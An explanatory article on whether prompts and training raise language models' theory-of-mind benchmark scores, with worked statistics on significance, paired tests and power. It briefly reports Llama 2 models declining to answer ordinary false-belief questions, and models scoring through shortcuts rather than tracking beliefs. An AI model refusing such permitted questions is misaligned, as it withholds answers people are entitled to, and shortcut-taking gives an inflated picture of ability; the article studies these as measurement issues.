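# Do prompting and training improve theory of mind in language models? How large the gains are and whether they are statistically significant

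## What theory-of-mind tests ask, and the ways of raising a model's score

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and feelings to other people, and to predict from these what they will do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists soon applied it to children. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) places the decisive step at around age four, when children come to understand that someone can hold a false belief and will act on it.

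Researchers now give the same kind of test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The results conflict. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a well-known study in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of classic tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. They also describe studies in which models failed after small changes to such stories that would hardly trouble a person. A related practical question is whether a model that does badly can be made to do better, either by wording the request differently or by training the model further.

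### The Sally-Anne story

Many of the tests are based on one short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

Sally will look for the marble in the basket because she did not see Anne move it to the box. Researchers call this a false-belief question, since it concerns what a character thinks after missing a change that the reader knows about. If Sally stays in the room and watches Anne, the same question becomes a true-belief question, and the answer is "the box". A good test needs both versions, because a model that always named the first container would get every false-belief question right without following the story, but would fail the true-belief questions. Psychologists usually add two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning,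 to check that the child or model has kept track of events.

Questions also differ in order, which *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of mental states one must attribute to answer them. "Where will Sally look?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second order. In the plain story both have the same answer, because Anne knows that Sally was out. The answers differ if Sally peeps through the window without Anne noticing, because Sally will then look in the box while Anne still expects her to look in the basket. Each further person in the chain adds an order, and a question about where the marble really is has order zero.

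### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. That percentage is hard to interpret without the chance score, the percentage expected from random guessing. Seven benchmarks appear repeatedly in the experiments on raising models' scores.

ToMi (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) is the closest to the Sally-Anne test. A script fills templates with names, rooms and containers, adds distracting sentences, and generates questions about reality, memory, and first- and second-order beliefs. The model has to name a place without a list of options. But a ToMi story has only two containers, according to *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), so naming one of them at random would be right about half the time.

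He et al. built the Hi-ToM benchmark to test higher orders of theory of mind, with questions running from order zero to order four. In each story, five characters take turns moving an object, and in half of the stories some of them then make deceptive claims about where it is. The model chooses among 15 containers, so the chance score is about 6.7%. A model could beat that by guessing only among the containers the story mentions. In one sample story in the paper, only three of the 15 appear, so the odds would be about one in three.

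*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a set of 5,000 first-order questions built from 200 story templates that GPT-4 filled in. Each question has two options, so chance is 50%. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap (the true-belief version) or does not (the false-belief version). Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also answers the matching true-belief question correctly, so guessing would score 25% on this joint measure.

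*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead of stories. It contains 256 of them, all generated, in which people leave and come back, and about 10,000 questions. In one conversation, after Kailey leaves to get coffee, the others talk about Linda's golden retriever, and the model has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The same missed fact is tested in several formats, including two-option questions, yes-or-no questions, lists of who knows what, and free answers. The chance score is 50% on the two-option questions and close to zero on the strictest measure, which requires a right answer in every format.

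Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenToM*, used language models to write 696 stories whose characters have personalities and intentions. Some of the questions are about feelings. Every question has two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score 50% or 33%. However, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, list three to six options for the OpenToM questions they used and a chance score of about 25%. OpenToM scores from different papers may not be comparable for this reason.

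*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories that avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks". A typical story involves a shopper and a grocery item with a hidden defect. Each story has three two-option questions: whether the person is likely to be aware of the hidden fact, what the person will do next, and whether that action was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each. According to Saxena and colleagues, leading models at the time scored above 95% on awareness, below 50% on behaviour and below 25% on reasonableness. The reasonableness score is far below chance, which suggests that the models consistently judged people as if they had known what only the reader knew.

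ExploreToM (2024) differs from the other tests because a search program assembles its stories and looks for those that a given model gets wrong. Some questions need a yes or no and others a short answer, so it too has no single chance score.

### Four places to intervene

A language model computes its output from the input text using billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Attempts to raise a model's score change either the input text (prompting) or the weights (training).

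The easiest way to try to raise a model's score is to change the prompt, the text that the model receives. A perspective-taking prompt instructs the model to work out what Sally knows or sees before it answers. A chain-of-thought prompt tells it to reason step by step, and a third kind of prompt includes a few solved examples. These prompts don't alter the model's weights, so their effect lasts only while the extra text is there. If the model first writes down what Sally saw, that list becomes part of the input to its final answer. Chen and colleagues point out that, in such staged methods, a mistake in the list carries over into the answer. Saxena and colleagues caution against concluding from a gain due to prompting that the model already had the ability, since solved examples can themselves supply relevant facts.

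General training includes pretraining and instruction tuning. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across a very large collection of text, and each error leads to a small change in its weights. Instruction tuning then adjusts the weights further using requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers questions instead of continuing them. Developers do this to make a generally useful model, so any gain in theory of mind is a by-product, perhaps of the novels and arguments between people in the data. The gain may also be an artefact if the data included the published tests.

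Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) aims at the target directly. Researchers take a finished model, show it stories with questions and correct answers, and adjust the weights so as to reduce the quantity

$$-\log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{story, question}).$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.11. Researchers often leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small set of additional ones, a technique known as LoRA. Whether training changes all the weights or only the added ones, the basic design of the model stays the same, and at test time it reads the same story as before. Any adjustment that makes the listed answers more likely lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with minds.

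In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, usually after some reasoning, and an automatic check rewards each correct one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose the model answers the Sally question eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, they all score exactly the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can take any form that leads to a correct one.

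### Why a higher score need not mean a better grasp of minds

If every story in a test followed the Sally-Anne template, a program could score 100% by checking whether the word "left" follows Sally's name before the word "moved" appears, and naming the first or last container accordingly. It would fail if somebody in the story telephoned Sally to tell her about the move. Sarıtaş and colleagues mention the usual name for this worry, the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unwitting cues from the people around it.

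The benchmarks' own data contain signs of such shortcuts. On Hi-ToM, He and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same answer to the first-order and second-order questions in 72.4% of cases, although the correct answers matched in only 30.9%. When they matched, the model could get the second-order question right by answering the easier first-order one. A solved example in the prompt may also allow a shortcut. On Gandhi and colleagues' hardest questions, which require working back from a person's actions to their beliefs, GPT-4's joint score was 40% with a plain prompt. Adding one solved example with its reasoning written out raised the score to 58% or 65%, depending on whether the story stated the person's initial belief. Gandhi and colleagues warn against reading this as stronger theory of mind, because copying the example's pattern is enough to solve most of their items.

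Training can also make a model's theory of mind look better than it is. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of FANToM and tested it on conversations about other topics. It beat the human scores on individual question formats, but scored well below people when it had to answer every format correctly about the same fact a character had missed. Someone who knew that Kailey had been out of the room should be able to answer correctly whether the question offers two choices or asks for a list of names.

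Hu and colleagues argue that a model can match human answers without arriving at them the way humans do, and they illustrate this with a hypothetical robot. Psychologists test whether an animal recognises itself by painting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to pass this test by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children.

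Failures can also be misleading. In one altered version of the classic tasks, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside, and models answer incorrectly. Gandhi and colleagues reply that the models are mistaken about what can be seen through glass or plastic, and that GPT-4 largely recovers once the story says that the character can see through the container. Hu and colleagues, who take the altered stories seriously, also concede that deliberately tricky items may measure general reasoning more than theory of mind. A single test can therefore understate or overstate a model's theory of mind. For a method tuned on a particular kind of story, the main risk is that the test makes the method look better than it is.

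### What to ask of each experiment

Gains are best measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. When He and colleagues asked models to reason step by step on Hi-ToM, the effect varied by model. GPT-3.5 rose from 27.5% to 35.5%, a gain of 8 points. GPT-4 started at 58.1% and gained 1.8 points, while Guanaco, a smaller open model, lost 2.3. The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. A training method may show a large gain over the untouched model but a much smaller one over the same model with a better prompt.

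"Chance" here means both the score of a blind guesser and the luck of which questions a benchmark includes. A benchmark is only a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Whether a gain of 8 points is more than luck depends above all on the number of questions, and it takes a great many to distinguish a gain of 1.8 points from luck.

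Researchers usually check whether a gain carries over to other tasks by using a held-out benchmark, whose questions and format were not used in training. A model should improve there if it has learned to track what people know, but not if it has only learned the patterns of a story generator. Conversations with real users are a harder test because they don't follow a template or provide a list of options.

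## How large a gain must be before it can be told from chance

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 theory-of-mind questions correctly. Researchers then rewrite the prompt or train the model further, and it scores 73% on the same questions. Some or all of that gain of 3 percentage points may be due to chance.

The 30 extra correct answers could be due to luck because the questions are only a sample. A score can measure accuracy on exactly those questions (benchmark accuracy) or estimate accuracy on all the similar questions that somebody might have written (generalized accuracy). These terms come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST, the US standards agency, released in February 2026. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the relevant measure for judging whether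 a model understands false beliefs. Miller (2024), whose *Adding Error Bars to Evals* is the source of most of the formulas below, also treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool.

### The error in a single score

Give each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the probability of a right answer. A right answer lies $1-p$ above the average and a wrong one lies $p$ below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

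$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error of the score:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 70% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/1000} = 0.0145$, or 1.45 points. If researchers drew many fresh sets of 1,000 questions, about 95% of the scores would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends the same distance on either side of the observed score, here from 67.2% to 72.8%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because the number of questions is under the square root.

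The new score of 73% lies just outside that interval, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the new score has a standard error of its own, 1.40 points. The variances of two independent scores add up, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.45^2 + 1.40^2} \approx 2.02 \text{ points}.$$

Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a z-score of $3/2.02 \approx 1.5$. By this calculation, the gain is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. The p-value is about 0.14, which means that chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction about 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 7 points.

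### Comparing the models question by question

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, but both models answered the same ones. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and left much of the gap between them intact. A paired test takes this into account by comparing the two models' answers question by question.

Suppose the researchers check the individual answers and find that the change fixed 70 questions the model used to get wrong and broke 40 that it used to get right. The other 890 came out as before. Each fixed question counts as +1, each broken one as −1 and the rest as 0. The average is 0.03, the same gain of 3 points. The variance of these numbers is their average square minus the square of their average:

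$$\frac{70+40}{1000} - 0.03^2 \approx 0.109, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.109}{1000}} \approx 1.05 \text{ points}.$$

Now z is about 2.9 and the p-value is about 0.004. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the same gain on the same questions is significant.

The benefit depends on how far the two models agree about which questions are hard. In general,

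$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question, about 0.73 in the example. If the answers before and after had nothing to do with each other, one would expect about 219 fixed questions and 189 broken ones. The gain would still be 3 points, but the standard error would go back up to 2.02. A model and a lightly retrained copy of it usually agree on most questions, which makes them well suited to a paired test. Miller calls the improvement "free" and asks researchers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models.

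Many papers report only the two averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for such cases, drawing on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference between two models of similar accuracy was about as large as the standard error of a single score. By that rule, the gain of 3 points has a standard error of about 1.45 points and a z-score of about 2.1, which is borderline. The rule assumes one answer per question, and it may be too cautious when comparing a model with its own retrained copy.

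### The smallest gain a test can detect

A significance test limits false alarms. Power concerns the opposite mistake, missing a gain that is real. The observed gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true gain were exactly that large, luck would push the observed gain below the line half the time, and the power would be 50%. For a power of 80%, the usual target, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The smallest gain that a test can reliably detect is therefore

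$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE} = 2.8 \times \mathrm{SE}.$$

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the smallest gain that can be reliably detected is about 5.7 points in an unpaired comparison and 2.9 in a paired one. The unpaired comparison would miss a true gain of 3 points about two times out of three.

Solving for the number of questions gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times V}{\delta^2},$$

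where $\delta$ is the gain to detect and $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. For an unpaired comparison at 70% accuracy, $V$ is about $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. To detect a gain of 1 point a benchmark would need $7.84 \times 0.42/0.01^2$ questions, or about 33,000. FANToM, the set of conversations that people leave and rejoin, has about 10,000. If the change altered 11% of the answers, as in the example, a paired test would need about 8,600. Miller works through a case in which detecting 3 points takes 969 questions even with pairing, and advises the makers of new benchmarks to write at least 1,000.

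### Stories, answers, training runs and prompts

All of this assumes that the questions are independent of one another. Theory-of-mind questions rarely are, because several of them usually share a story. SimpleToM has three for each story, and FANToM about 39 for each conversation. A model that misreads a story may get all of its questions wrong, so five questions about one story tell us less than five questions about five stories. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's correction adds up, within each cluster, how far the scores lie above or below the overall average, and then squares each cluster's total:

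$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}.$$

Here $D_c$ is the total for cluster $c$, and $n$ is still the number of questions. When the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their distances from it add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If every story has $m$ questions and the results on any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the correction amounts to multiplying the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$.

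Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example came from 200 stories with five questions each, and the gains and losses within a story had a correlation of 0.3. The paired standard error would grow by a factor of 1.48, from 1.05 to 1.55 points, and z would fall to 1.94, so the gain would no longer be significant. Miller found larger corrections in real results on two tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It was only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a school reading test.

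The same problem affects the bootstrap, a popular alternative to the formula. A computer draws a new set of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. If the questions come in clusters, the computer has to draw whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asked models each question in six paraphrases, so it resampled whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

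Random sampling of answers is another source of error. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so it may answer the Sally question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. The variance of a single answer has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between questions} + \text{average variance between answers to one question}.$$

The standard error of a score already reflects both the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. Researchers can reduce the variance from the second source by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions from 0 to 1. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance, and the randomness in the answers contributes 1/6. Asking every question twice removes a third of the total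 variance and asking four times removes half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. Answers to the same question form a cluster, so four answers to each of 1,000 questions should not be treated as 4,000 independent results.

Wang found that repeating questions helps in practice, because variation between answers to the same question usually exceeded variation between questions once the models were paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models at 50% accuracy had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the models and averaging their repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, even though this takes less computation than repeating questions. If the model in the example above always gave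 its likelier answer on a true-or-false test, the variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance would stay the same, and repeating the questions could no longer reduce it.

Training also involves chance. A random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights, so a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, more of the pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, while on HellaSwag, fewer did. A significant result can therefore show that one trained model beats the original without showing that another run of the same training would. If the true accuracies of models from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the 3-point gain from a single run would rise from 1.05 to 1.45.

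Some researchers repeat the training with several seeds and calculate the confidence interval from the spread of the results. If three runs gained 2, 3 and 4 points, the interval would be about 0.5 to 5.5, which is wide because three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. It may still be too narrow, because all three models answered the same questions. If those questions happened to suit the method, they would have raised all three scores.

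The remaining source of error is the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many of the replies ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded that wording. Scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of the error due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The problem is more serious for an experiment on perspective-taking prompts, because the experiment varies the wording deliberately. If it compares one perspective-taking prompt with one ordinary prompt, it can't separate the effect of taking a perspective from the effect of the particular wording.

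| Source of error | Confidence interval over questions | Confidence interval over training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions the test contains | Included | Left out |
| Several questions sharing a story | Included only with a correction for clusters | Left out |
| Random sampling of answers | Included | Included, if every run draws new answers |
| Random variation between training runs | Left out | Included |
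| Wording of the prompt | Left out | Left out |

Saxena and colleagues compared prompts, worked examples and small weight updates. They ran every experiment with three seeds and reported 95% bootstrap intervals from 2,000 resamples. Most studies in this field do less, but neither repeated seeds nor resampling shows how much the results would change with a different prompt.

### Many comparisons and small studies

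A 5% risk of a false positive applies to a single test. A paper that tries four methods on five benchmarks makes 20 comparisons, and if none of the methods worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The paired result in the example, with its p-value of 0.004, would still be significant as one of 10 comparisons (threshold 0.005) but not as one of 20 (threshold 0.0025). Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the full Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer comparison, and so on until a result misses its threshold.

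Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction to the 36 pairwise comparisons between nine models' published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. These gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were each a little more than two standard errors, so they would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the individual answers are not public, and some of the three gaps might have been significant in a paired test.

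Choosing the best of several attempts similarly exaggerates the gain, even when nobody runs a significance test. Messing gives the expected exaggeration for $K$ attempts as the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, multiplied by the standard deviation of the noise. For ten prompts, that average maximum is about 1.5. If the prompts were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scoring prompt would look about 1.5 points better than it is. Retesting that prompt on new questions would remove the exaggeration.

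Small studies also tend to overstate the effects they detect. With a standard error of 2.02 points, only a gain of about 4 points or more is significant. If the true gain is 3 points, every significant positive estimate is therefore too high, and these estimates average about 5.3 points. A true gain of 1 point would produce a significant positive estimate only about 7% of the time, and those estimates would average almost 5 points. If researchers mainly publish significant results, the gains reported by small experiments will shrink when someone repeats the work with more questions.

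### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose the same training raises the score by 0.5 points on a held-out benchmark, with an unpaired standard error of 2 points. The confidence interval runs from −3.4 to 4.4, so the gain is not significant. But the test is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a gain of 3 points, which counted as a success on the first benchmark.

To show that a method makes no real difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide beforehand the largest change they would count as negligible, say 2 points in either direction. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change, which extends 1.645 standard errors each way, lies entirely within those bounds. With a paired standard error of 1.05 points, the interval around a gain of 0.5 runs from −1.2 to 2.2, so even this more precise experiment fails to show equivalence within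 2 points, though it would show equivalence within 3. Kaplan planned to state such limits for every comparison that showed no difference, and also ran a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be zero, so detecting one means the measurement is faulty.

If a method's gain is significant on one benchmark but not on another, that alone doesn't show that the method works better on the first. For example, if the gains are 3 and 0.5 points, each with a standard error of 1.05, the difference between them is 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.48, which is not significant (z = 1.7). To claim that training on some stories doesn't carry over to others, a paper needs to test that difference, or at least report a result on the held-out stories precise enough to rule out a gain similar to the one on the training stories.

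### The tests by name

Researchers often use tests that don't assume a bell curve. Experiments on theory of mind have used five such tests, and Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used four of them in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*

- McNemar's test compares the number of questions that a change fixed with the number it broke. For 70 and 40 it asks how often 110 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, and the answer is about 0.6% of the time.
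- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares paired scores on a scale, such as ratings of the same conversation from 1 to 10. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases.
- The Mann-Whitney test compares scores from two separate groups by ranking them all together and checking whether one group tends to rank higher.
- Fisher's exact test compares the proportions of passes and failures in two separate groups, and works with small numbers.
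- The Friedman test compares three or more options that each person has ranked, and checks whether some options rank higher than others across people.

The Mann-Whitney and Fisher tests do not account for pairing. When two models have done the same tasks, these tests will usually miss gains that a paired test could detect.

### Error bars in published evaluations

Most of these methods are decades old, but researchers who evaluate language models have been slow to adopt them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside each score, correcting for clusters, averaging over several answers, pairing the questions, and working out the power before running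 the experiment.

Even when researchers report a standard error, it is often too small. In two of Messing's applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also allowed for the choice of prompt and of AI judge, a language model that grades the answers. Messing also used one judge and one prompt to replace the human voters on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between pairs of chatbot replies. Adding data made the 95% intervals less reliable, because they kept narrowing around that one judge's ratings. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the true value only 78% of the time. These figures don't carry over directly to theory-of-mind tests with fixed answers, since the judge caused most of the error in the safety application. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the ordinary intervals contained the true value 91% and 93%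 of the time in the two smallest experiments, close to the intended 95%.

Some intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, including those reported for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computing tasks. These intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and the software that connects a model to them, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

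The usual formulas for error bars become unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these error bars are often far too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 30 out of 30 questions right, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were certain to be 100%. Wilson's interval, an alternative that Chandrahas's software provides, runs from about 89% to 100%. The bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width, because every resample of 30 correct answers is perfect too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations of small evaluations and warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

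Arawjo also found that significance tests on an AI judge's raw scores produce too many false positives. Close agreement between the judge and human raters does not prevent this. On many measures of agreement for numerical ratings, the risk was highest where agreement was "almost perfect". A judge's scores may nearly always match those of human raters and still be slightly too high for longer replies. If a new prompt makes a model's replies longer, this bias will look like a gain, and with enough replies the gain will be statistically significant. Arawjo proposes having people rate a random sample of the replies, using their ratings to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the comparison for it.

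## Perspective-taking prompts: SimToM and its successors

When a language model is asked about Sally's marble, its prompt contains the whole story, including the move that Sally missed. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed removing that part before asking the question. The method, SimToM, uses two prompts instead of one and needs no training. Later work on perspective-taking prompts usually includes a comparison with SimToM.

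In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk for a latte. A man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking, and she then adds cinnamon and serves the drink. The first prompt contains the story and asks which events the woman knows about. A good answer lists everything except the swap. The second prompt contains only this list and asks which latte the woman believes the customer got. The list doesn't mention oat milk, so the model has little reason to choose it. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt includes the whole story, and models often answer "oat milk", which is what the customer got.

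Wilf and colleagues took the idea from Simulation Theory, an account of human theory of mind associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that people first imagine themselves in another person's position, with that person's beliefs and goals, and then work out what they would think or do. The two prompts correspond to these steps. The main rival, theory-theory, holds that people apply commonsense rules about minds, for example that someone sees an object if it is in front of them and nothing blocks the view.

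In practice, SimToM's prompts also draw on the rival theory. For ToMi, the first prompt states three rules, including that characters who leave a room no longer know what happens in it. The BigToM version tells the model to copy the story unchanged if the last sentence says that the character noticed the unexpected event, and otherwise to keep only the sentences before that event. This instruction fits the template used for BigToM's stories and would be of little use for stories with a different structure.

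Wilf and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's open model Llama 2. They used 800 BigToM questions, 200 of each of four types, split evenly between false and true beliefs. They also used 1,000 ToMi questions, of which 400 were about false beliefs, 400 about true beliefs and 200 about memory or reality. Models sometimes answered ToMi questions with the name of a room, so the researchers listed the two containers as options, which makes the chance score 50% on both benchmarks. They set the temperature to 0 to make the answers reproducible.

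### How the baseline sets the size of the gain

GPT-4 answered 25.5% of the ToMi false-belief questions correctly with a plain prompt, 74.25% with a generic chain-of-thought prompt, and 87.75% with SimToM. SimToM therefore improved on the plain prompt by 62 points but on chain of thought by only 13.5. On BigToM's false-belief questions, GPT-4 scored 93.25% with chain of thought and 92.0% with SimToM.

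The plain score of 25.5% is suspect because it is almost ten standard errors below chance (guessing on 400 two-option questions would average 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 points). Wilf and colleagues point out that the Llama models often declined to answer, which counted as an error. A model that declined half the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 25%. For Llama 2, they added a line to the SimToM prompts forbidding the reply that there was not enough information. The plain prompt they printed has no such line, so some of the gain for these models may come from fewer refusals.

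Refusals probably don't explain GPT-4's score. It got 2% of the first-order false-belief questions right and 99.5% of the matching true-belief questions, which would be expected if it nearly always named the object's real location. This is a genuine failure on false beliefs, but a small change of prompt or model can reverse it. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with the later model GPT-4o, which scored 80.2% with a plain prompt and 88.1% with SimToM, a gain of about 8 points.

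Wilf and colleagues reported no standard errors or significance tests, but their scores and question counts are enough to run unpaired tests. GPT-4 scored 13.5 points higher with SimToM than with chain of thought on ToMi, a significant gain (standard error 2.7, z = 4.9). On BigToM, it scored 1.25 points lower with SimToM, which is not a significant difference (z = −0.7). Testing four models on two benchmarks, on false-belief questions alone and on all questions, gives 16 comparisons between SimToM and chain of thought. SimToM's advantage is significant in 12 of them after Holm's correction.

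Llama2-7b's gain across all ToMi questions, from 44.5% with the plain prompt to 48.1%, is of borderline statistical significance. The unpaired standard error is 2.2 points, which gives z = 1.6 and a confidence interval from −0.8 to 8.0. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 and raise z to 2.3. That would be statistically significant if it were the only test in the paper, but it is one of 32 gains in the main results. Both scores are also below the 50% expected from guessing.

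### True beliefs and the rules about rooms

The true-belief questions show whether a prompt has merely made the model assume the character is ignorant. On BigToM, SimToM raised Llama2-7b's false-belief score from 47.5% to 70.5% but lowered its true-belief score from 59.75% to 44.0%. The average gain across both kinds of question was 3.6 points, which is not statistically significant.

The detailed ToMi results show a similar trade-off for GPT-3.5. Wilf and colleagues also report a control that adds SimToM's three rules about rooms to the chain-of-thought prompt.

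| Model and prompt (ToMi) | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 67.25% | 54.25% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 34.0% | 77.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought with the rules | 78.75% | 48.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3.5, SimToM | 81.0% | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4, plain | 25.5% | 90.75% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 74.25% | 61.75% | 68.0% |
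| GPT-4, SimToM | 87.75% | 81.75% | 84.8% |

SimToM's most striking gain for GPT-3.5 was 47 points over chain of thought on false-belief questions, but this falls to about 10 points when true-belief questions count equally. Most of the gain also disappears when the chain-of-thought prompt includes the rules. Chain of thought then reached 78.75% on false beliefs, and SimToM's remaining lead of 2.25 points is not significant (z = 0.8). Wilf and colleagues concluded that the rules did not artificially inflate SimToM's advantage. That is fair for the total score, where SimToM led chain of thought with the rules by 6.2 points, but about two thirds of that lead came from the memory and reality questions, which don't involve anyone's beliefs.

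The evidence for SimToM is stronger with GPT-4. Compared with chain of thought, SimToM improved GPT-4's scores on both kinds of question and raised the average by 17 points. The paper reports no result for GPT-4 with the rules added to a chain-of-thought prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain the rules alone would have produced.

### What the filtering step contributes

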